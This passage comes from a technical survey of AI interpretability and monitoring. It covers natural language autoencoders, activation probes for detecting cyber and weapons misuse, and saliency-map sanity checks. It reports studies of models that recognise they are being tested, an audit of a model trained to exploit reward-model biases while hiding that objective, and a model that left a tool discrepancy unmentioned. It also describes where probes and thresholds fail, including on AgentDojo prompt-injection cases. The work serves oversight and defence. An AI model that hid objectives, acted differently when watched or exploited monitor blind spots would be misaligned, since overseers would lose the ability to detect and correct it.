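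Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might simply make a model more likely to say "mouse". The odd-number experiment avoids this problem because the researchers' edit did not name the answer they were looking for. They changed the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, and the resulting vector made the model give odd numbers more often than a random vector did.

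### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test may reveal little about a model's normal behaviour if the model recognises it as a test. Developers usually notice this only when the model writes that it is being tested. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test, but a description of one of its activations included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

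To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model grade the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts. A transcript counted as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts met this criterion. In seven of those ten, the model's output never stated that it was in a test. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, two met the criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

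The researchers could not check directly what the model believed, so they tested whether the measure changed as expected. On all six evaluations they tried, steering the model towards a direction for evaluation raised the measure, and steering it away lowered the measure. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

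The percentages themselves mean little, because they depend on the rule that one flagged description in 50 makes a transcript count as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested, because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where it said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

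A model asked afterwards whether it thought it was in a test might work out that it was only when asked, or it might not answer honestly. A verbalizer has just one activation from the original run, so it has less material for new inferences.

### An audit of a hidden objective

An autoencoder is more useful if it helps someone discover a problem they didn't know about. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective that Marks and colleagues had designed. The model's training text included invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

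Auditing agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 each questioned the model and wrote a report. A report succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Finding only that the model was fond of chocolate was not enough. Some agents could also use the autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data.

| Data the agent could search | Without the natural language autoencoder | With it |
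|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier tools had not succeeded reliably | Agents could find the root cause |
| Pretraining text only | Search worked well, because it soon found the invented documents | No benefit |
| Pretraining text and later training data | Less successful, because agents mostly searched the later data | More successful |

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. Neither kind of autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents. The natural language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of biases the agents found, so it helped by connecting a strange behaviour to its cause.

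The result depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. Descriptions from one trained two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned particular biases. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may also not know which layer to choose.

The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so its weights contained information about the invented study. When it named the study, that information may have come from the activation, or the activation may have held only a weaker hint and the verbalizer's weights supplied the rest. This may not matter much for an audit, because the information came from the suspect model either way. It matters more if the description is supposed to report what one activation contains.

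The Jacobian lens provides some independent support, because it has no text-writing model that could add knowledge of its own. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model with a hidden objective from the same study by Marks and colleagues. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens found neither word at the same points in the first model's answers.

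### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers a researcher's question about a model's activations, such as what language a text is in or whether the model suspects it is being tested. Researchers train it on activations whose content they already know, for example because an instruction earlier in the conversation set the topic. Training a natural language autoencoder doesn't require knowing the content in advance, and its descriptions can include things nobody thought to ask about.

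Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that oracles trained starting from their verbalizer did better than oracles trained starting from the unmodified model. But first training the model to reproduce the words just before the activation took less compute and often worked as well.

Simple rephrasings of a question shifted the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented answers. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an oracle can use the question itself to guess the answer. If someone asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess, so a verbalizer that mentions Russian without being asked provides stronger evidence. Their oracles were trained on a single narrow set of questions, so better training might reduce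 both problems.

### Confabulated details

Natural language autoencoders also confabulate, meaning that their descriptions present false details as fact. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input against the input. Broad claims about the theme were right more often than names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

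Better reconstruction does not necessarily remove false details, partly because the loss does not penalize the verbalizer for including details that the reconstructor ignores. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

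A verbalizer can also add information that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation represented only "an animal that spins webs", a language model could add that the animal has eight legs, because it learned this about spiders in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders compute much simpler functions, so they are less able to add information in this way. Readers can check a description's claims about the input against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model believes or plans this way.

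### A rival description with one false claim

In the draft paper *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) argues that the training objective does not require a description to rule anything out. Training rewards a description when the activation can be reconstructed from it, and never compares it with a false description of the same activation. A description could therefore identify the activation but give little help in deciding which of two detailed accounts is true.

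He tested this on one published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using the reconstructor as the judge. The judge turned each candidate description into a vector and measured how closely its direction matched the real activation. The judge's task should be easier than a human overseer's, because the overseer never has the real activation for comparison.

In the first test, the verbalizer's description was compared with descriptions of other conversations. It won all 320 comparisons, eight for each of 40 conversations. The second test compared the description with copies in which one claim had been changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2 per cent of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50. With 35 conversations, the standard error was 6.7 percentage points and the 95 per cent interval was 47.1 to 72.8, so the result is compatible with guessing.

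The angles between the vectors show why. The reconstruction already missed the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error, so the reconstruction ended up hardly any further from the target. The judge was more sensitive to new wording than to a false claim. Rivals with one false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

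The figure of 60.2 per cent measures how well the reconstructor can tell an original claim from an altered one, not the share of claims in the descriptions that are true. A verbalizer might write "trademark" correctly even if the reconstructor barely responds when that word is changed. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true. Since verbalizers confabulate, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50 per cent.

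All the false claims concerned the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could have checked them. Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's plans or intentions, which matter most for oversight. The reconstructor might do better or worse on those. He recommends evaluating autoencoders against equally specific rivals and adding a comparison between true and false descriptions to their training.

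### How to read the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for themes instead of details. They give a claim more weight if it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, because recurring claims about the input were more often true. However, a verbalizer could make the same mistake about each of these tokens, since neighbouring activations are similar. The check has been tested only on claims about the input.

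They also use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check by other means, as they did with the Russian answers. In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features inside the model affect one another and the output, supported this. It showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the question, and that the model's answer depended more on that earlier result than on the tool's.

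Some of the descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before it. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, and they did not take the word "deception" as evidence that it had planned to mislead the user.

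## Monitoring a network while it runs

Verbalizers are too slow to check live traffic token by token. A monitor instead computes a single score for a property chosen in advance, such as whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. It can update the score at every token. If the score crosses a threshold, the operator's software can stop the answer, pass the exchange to a classifier that uses more compute, or alert a person.

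Timing matters most when nobody can undo the effects of an output. Suppose an agent is about to send a company's files to a stranger. An explanation computed afterwards might identify the line in an email that prompted this, but the files would already have been sent. A probe's score computed before the action could let the software block it.

### What a probe adds to a text classifier

Probes and attribution differ in what they measure as well as in speed. A program could also compute attribution during the run, using a backward pass for each token. The scores would show which earlier words each token depended on, but the program would need another method to judge whether the answer was dangerous.

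A text classifier can also intervene while a model is still answering. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reads the prompt, then the answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes it. The classifier is a language model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, so a second model has to process every token of the exchange.

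A probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, and copying them adds little delay. For a model with 46 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer takes 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A forward pass through a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

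Probes might also be more accurate than text classifiers if the original run held information that is hard to recover from the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested whether monitors need the original activations. In their main task, a model judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. A monitor then predicted whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

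The monitors were LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that were switched on after the exchange and let the model answer a question about it. One monitor learned from the original runs. Others learned from runs in which the same model processed a paraphrase of the exchange, its exact text in a single message, or its exact text with an added system instruction. All of them had to predict what happened in the original run.

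For Qwen3-14B, the AUC was 0.96 with the original runs, 0.95 with either version of the exact text and 0.88 with the paraphrase. Across four models, the original runs improved on the best alternative by at most 0.014. The advantage was often larger where paraphrasing the prompt changed the correct prediction. Most of the monitors' accuracy therefore didn't depend on the original activations, which suggests that the main benefit of reading them is saving computation. The experiment doesn't show how well a different model could do from the text, because every version went through the same model. LoRA adapters are also much more powerful than linear probes.

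Some direct comparisons favour probes more clearly. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for sabotage outperformed every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, and used a fraction of the compute. It also warns that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

A model's confidence in its answer often detects errors better than a probe does, but the probe's score is available earlier. Roy and colleagues suggest using that score to trigger a document search when the model seems likely to answer wrongly.

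### From token scores to one score

The designer of a monitor first chooses which layers to read. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a single layer halfway through the model, which let them save its activations to disk once and train many probes on them. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one long vector, and their probes did worse with fewer layers.

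A linear probe gives a score for every token, and pooling combines these into one score for the exchange. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens, mean pooling and attention pooling compute

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

Here $a_j$ is a second learned score that sets the weight of token $j$. Maximum pooling takes the highest $s_j$. A rolling window averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, for example ten, and the monitor takes the highest average. An exponential moving average mixes each new score with the previous average, here in equal parts, and the monitor takes the highest value.

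Suppose the harmful tokens are next to one another and each scores 5, all other tokens score −1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. For attention pooling, suppose also that $a_j$ is 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so each harmful token has about 148 times the weight of a harmless one.

| Pooling | 200 tokens, 100 harmful | 1,000,000 tokens, 100 harmful | 1,000,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 5 |
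|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 5.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Window of ten, then maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.4 |

Mean and attention pooling miss the harmful passage in the long text because the harmless tokens outweigh it. Maximum pooling catches it, but also flags harmless texts over a single stray high score, which becomes more likely as the text gets longer. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, maximum pooling would flag 0.02 per cent of harmless 200-token texts and 63 per cent of harmless million-token texts. The ten-token window does best here because a stray token's nine neighbours pull the average down.

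A monitor can update all of these at each new token without rereading the text. Attention pooling needs only two running totals, one for the numerator and one for the denominator. Kramár and colleagues point out that the computation it requires therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

### Long prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They studied only the input, so their results don't show how well a probe would flag an answer while the model is still writing it. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because harmless requests can look very similar. For example, a student may ask how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked, or a programmer may ask the model to check code for weaknesses.

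The training set had 3,175 prompts, almost all of them short. The validation set, used to choose thresholds, contained only short attacks and short harmless prompts unrelated to coding. The test set added harmless security questions, conversations with several turns, and long prompts, none of which were in the validation set. The long prompts were short requests surrounded by code from public repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. No prompt appeared in more than one set.

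The comparison of classifiers used a weighted average of their error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
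| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean and attention probes missed most of the long attacks, as in the invented example. A probe trained with attention pooling and then run with maximum pooling caught every long attack but also flagged 43.97 per cent of the long harmless prompts. The rolling-window probe avoided both problems, even though its training data contained no long prompts. It uses attention to weight the tokens within each window, so a single heavily weighted token can still dominate a window. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

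The rolling-window probe missed 8.58 per cent of short attacks and 26.25 per cent of attacks spread over several turns. A probe's results also depended on its random starting weights, so Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes for each design and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This usually lowered the error by about 0.3 percentage points. The choice of design mattered more, with the typical error falling from 6.4 per cent for the mean probe to 2.5 per cent for the best design.

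A prompted classifier is a language model that receives the user's prompt along with instructions for judging it. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The paper says one of its probes outperformed all the language models, but in its main results Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error, at 2.04 per cent against 2.50 per cent for that probe. The error bars are wide enough that the order could change.

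### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the probe for easy cases and a language model for the rest. It labels a prompt harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and harmful if the score is above an upper one. Prompts with scores in between go to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which the rolling-window probe defers some prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe deferred 8 per cent of prompts, the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone. This is possible because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, especially when the probe's score is extreme.

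The size of the saving is less certain. The paper's appendix gives the share of deferred prompts as about 3 per cent instead of 8. Elsewhere the paper says a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean deferring about 2 per cent of prompts, if those were of average length. Kramár and colleagues also compared thresholds on the test data, which may make the best cascade look slightly better than it would on new prompts. They consider this a minor problem because they varied only one quantity.

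Google now uses probes for cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the deployment.

### Probes on Claude's answers

Anthropic's probe scores the exchange while Claude is writing. This makes training harder, because the label applies to the whole exchange but the probe must give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the lesson, since one of the two is labelled harmful.

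Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by changing how much each token counts in training. They first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one stray score matters less. If $\bar z_t$ is the average at token $t$, that token's error has the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

If the average is −4 at a token in the lesson and 3 at a token in the weapon instructions, the second token counts about 1,100 times as much as the first. The probe can then score the lesson as harmless with almost no penalty. In the exchange that stays harmless, a high score anywhere gets a large weight and a large penalty. This suits a live monitor because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. The smoothing and the weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

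During a run, the monitor replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which needs to store only one number between tokens. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a final score of 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. Averaging helps most when the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In tests, the scores of the probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. The probe's and classifier's scores were still somewhat correlated, so their errors aren't independent.

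Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the text classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous system | Share of traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
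| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the single text classifier, which uses the most computation of any system in the table. Part of that reduction came from a newer text classifier and more efficient software, both introduced before Anthropic added the probe. Compared with the two text classifiers in sequence, the reduction is about eightfold. The first of those classifiers accounted for 77 per cent of the pair's computation, so replacing it with a probe that uses almost none would lower the pair's figure from 27.8 to about 6.4. Sending 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage instead of about 10 per cent lowers it to 3.5.

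The system with the probe flagged slightly more traffic than the two systems above it, which use more compute. The flag rate doesn't measure how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, or how many harmful ones the system missed.

### Base rates

Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a probe that catches 90 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent will raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

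| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,999 |
| Kept by a second stage | about 86 | about 100 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms are true. For half to be true, the probe would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009 per cent while still catching 90 per cent of harmful exchanges.

The second stage in the table examines only 10,089 exchanges, about 1 per cent of the traffic. It keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, so about 46 per cent of the remaining alarms are true. It can't recover the ten harmful exchanges that the probe missed, and it misses four or five more.

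These figures assume that the second stage's errors are independent of the probe's. If both tend to mistake questions about laboratory safety for requests about weapons, the second stage might keep 20 per cent of the probe's false alarms instead of 1 per cent. That would leave about 2,000 false alarms alongside the 86 true alarms. An operator should therefore measure the second stage's error rate on exchanges that the probe has flagged, because the rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower.

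### Whether a threshold holds on new data

An operator usually sets the threshold on one collection of harmless cases and then applies it to others. Gao tested whether thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 5 or 10 per cent still did so on new data.

The first difficulty is deciding whether to count false alarms per check or per task. If a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time it checks a harmless task, and makes ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. A monitor that scores every token checks far more often, though neighbouring scores are not independent. The operator can avoid this problem by setting the alarm threshold from the highest score in each complete task.

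The operator also needs enough harmless cases to set a threshold. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. The chance that more than 5 per cent of future harmless cases will exceed it is at most $0.95^m$, which falls below 5 per cent when $m$ reaches 59. If the limit is 10 per cent of future cases instead, 29 cases are enough. One of Gao's four datasets had only 23 harmless cases, so he set no threshold for it.

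The limits held on two datasets, one of high-stakes messages and one of requests that a model might refuse. Probes that used only activations caught 50 to 78 per cent of the target cases, depending on the dataset and the limit.

Monitors raised more false alarms than intended on AgentDojo, a test in which an agent reads a tool's result that contains a malicious instruction. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. With a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 10 per cent of cases, the main activation probe raised them in 18.7 per cent. A monitor that combined activations with the text reached 20.0 per cent, as did one that used only the text, so the problem was not specific to probes. If the new cases had resembled those used to set the threshold,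 the chance of a rate as high as 18.7 per cent would have been about 0.2 per cent.

Another AgentDojo probe had an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts. At the 5 per cent setting, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction and raised no false alarms. This can happen because AUC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless examples, while a strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless ones. Suppose 95 of 100 harmless cases score 0, the other five score 10, and every harmful case scores 5. The AUC is 0.95, but any threshold that allows fewer than five false alarms catches nothing.

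Gao's AgentDojo test had 75 cases with a safe attempt and 38 with an unsafe one, just under the minimum of 40 he had set for unsafe cases. It covers one model and one kind of attack, so it doesn't show how often thresholds fail in general. But Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a similar problem with a probe for violations of regulations and safety policies. The probe's direction still partly worked on new text datasets, but keeping the old threshold, which was meant to catch 95 per cent of violations, raised false-alarm rates to between 77 and 94 per cent. They recommend resetting the threshold for each domain.

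None of the changes in these tests were meant to fool the monitor, and a probe that is accurate on ordinary data may still fail against someone trying to defeat it.

### What a score leaves unexplained

A monitor can give a high score for "violation" without relying on the rule it is supposed to enforce. Sadhu and colleagues tested for this in their own probe and in guard models, which are text classifiers that check other models' inputs and outputs. In one example, the rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept it for 400. A guard model flagged the case correctly, but still flagged it when the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one or removed it.

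Throughout the tests, every guard model and probe remained just as accurate when the researchers deleted, shuffled or replaced the rules. Some guard models never receive the rule, so they could not have used it. One that does receive it cited the position of the right clause 91 to 95 per cent of the time, yet its verdict barely changed when the researchers swapped that clause for one that allowed the behaviour. The detectors were responding to scenarios that sounded like violations. A company that reported these alarms to a regulator as breaches of a particular rule would be claiming more than the scores support.

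Attribution can help investigate an alarm, because a probe's score also depends on the input. For example, an investigator could remove the 90-day rule from the prompt (occlusion) and find that the score stays the same. This kind of test explains the probe's score, but not the behaviour of the monitored model. If a probe for malicious instructions stops an agent before it sends an email, the high score may mean that the agent was about to obey the instruction, or that it had recognised the instruction and was going to ignore it.

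## Tests in which the right answer is known

Someone who judges a saliency map by eye may be convinced by one that depends only on the photograph and not on what the network has learned. For example, an edge detector would highlight the bird in a photograph labelled "bird" without using the network at all.

To check an explanation, researchers need cases where they already know what the network relies on. They can erase what the network has learned and see whether the explanation changes, or build in a fault and see whether the explanation reveals it. The main tests of this kind on image classifiers date from 2017 to 2023. Researchers have since planted hidden behaviours in language models and asked others to find them.

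### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared its saliency maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that shows what the trained network learned should change a lot.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test that randomises more and more of a network's layers, starting at the last and working back to the first, and draws a new saliency map at each stage. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. The networks tested included Inception v3, trained on photographs, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

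The plain gradient maps and the Grad-CAM heat maps changed, but the Guided Backprop maps barely did, even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but replaces negative values with zero at each ReLU in the backward pass, which makes the pictures look cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also barely changed. The Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps were the most similar to the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues that helps explain this. It found that Guided Backprop seems to partly reconstruct the input.

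With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A four-pixel image shows how this can happen. Suppose the pixels are (0, 0, 1, 1), the trained network's gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.8, 0.6) and the random network's is (−0.4, 0.3, −0.7, 0.9). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) for the trained network and (0, 0, −0.7, 0.9) for the random one. If the map ignores signs, both networks seem to rely on the last two pixels, because a black pixel scores zero whatever the gradient is. For the same reason, the map for a white digit on a black background can show the digit's shape with either network.

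Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps again differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

### Disputes about the randomisation test

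The result depends partly on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network and a trained one might both respond to the digit, and a map that highlights it would then be right for both.

They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they paired small photographs from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. An untrained network's Guided Backprop map highlighted both photographs. After training, the network was right about 77 per cent of the time, and its map highlighted only the espresso. In another task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the maps of the trained and random networks again differed.

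These examples refute the claim that Guided Backprop maps never depend on the model, but they don't show that the method is reliable on an ordinary photograph, where a random network may still produce nearly the same map as a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the network, but they doubt that the test can be used to choose between methods, because both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop pass it on their tasks.

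Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures similarity. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{c + 2\,m_A m_B}{c + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{k + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{k + v_A + v_B}.$$

Here $m$ is the average score in a patch, $v$ the variance, cov the covariance between the two maps, and $c$ and $k$ are constants. Two identical maps score 1. If a method's maps are pure noise, their covariance is about zero. With variances of 1 and a $k$ of 0.01, the second factor is then 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. The method would pass the test almost perfectly, although its maps contain no information about the network. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they pass.

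The choice of similarity measure already mattered in the 2018 results. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing and Guided Backprop as failing, but the two had similar SSIM scores on Inception v3.

Binder and colleagues also object that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after layers are randomised. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing computed from them can respond to it either, so the lake should stay blank on the map. In VGG-16, an image classifier, they randomised everything above the twelfth layer and found that the lake and the grass stayed irrelevant in maps drawn with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In ResNet-34, whose layers have shortcuts around them, randomising a single layer left the network's category scores correlated with the original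 ones, so the network had changed less than the test assumes.

Binder and his co-authors also compared the results with an occlusion test, which blurs regions of the image in order of their scores and measures how the prediction changes. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomisation test. Binder and several of his co-authors had helped to develop LRP, but anyone can check the argument about noise from the formula. The occlusion test has a weakness too, since it runs the network on altered images, which the network may handle differently from real ones.

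The randomisation test can therefore show that a method's maps ignore the model on a given task, but a large change in the maps is only weak evidence that they are faithful. Researchers still use the test routinely. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Maps made of random noise would also have had low similarity.

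### Concept activation vectors

A saliency map scores pixels, so someone who wants to know whether a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes has to judge many maps by eye. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that tests a named concept. The user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear probe to separate their activations at one layer. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept activation vector $v$.

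The method, called TCAV, then measures how fast the score for "zebra" rises as the activations move in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, and $h$ computes the zebra score from them. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the gradients for three photographs are (1, 0), (2, −1) and (−1, 0.5). The dot products are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, so the TCAV score is 2/3. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1.

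TCAV combines a probe with a gradient, so it can distinguish a concept that is only decodable from one that affects the output. In network A, the small fire alarm, a probe decodes the lights perfectly from $h_2$, and the concept vector for the lights points along that unit. The output doesn't change in that direction, so the TCAV score is zero. Because TCAV relies on a gradient, it can still miss the effect of a larger change.

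Any set of pictures produces some direction, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe many times, typically 500, against different random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

To test TCAV against saliency maps, Kim and colleagues trained four classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption at the bottom. The networks differed in how often the captions in their training pictures matched the label. To find out what each network relied on, the researchers removed the captions from the test images. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the picture. By this approximate measure, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, but the results for cucumbers varied between networks.

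Fifty paid participants then looked at saliency maps from one of two networks, one trained with captions that were always right and the other with captions that were always random. Integrated gradients produced some of the maps, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, produced the rest. The participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

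| Method | Result in the caption experiment |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps, judged by people | Right about which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50% |
| TCAV scores | Closely followed the approximate answer in a chart, with no single accuracy figure |

Participants were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. When one kind of map led them to the right answer, the other kind did not. However, the comparison favours TCAV, because participants had to interpret the maps, whereas Kim and colleagues compared the TCAV scores with the right answer themselves.

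### Shortcuts planted in medical images

The participants in the caption experiment knew which two things to compare, but an engineer checking a medical classifier often doesn't know what to look for. For example, earlier researchers found that a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

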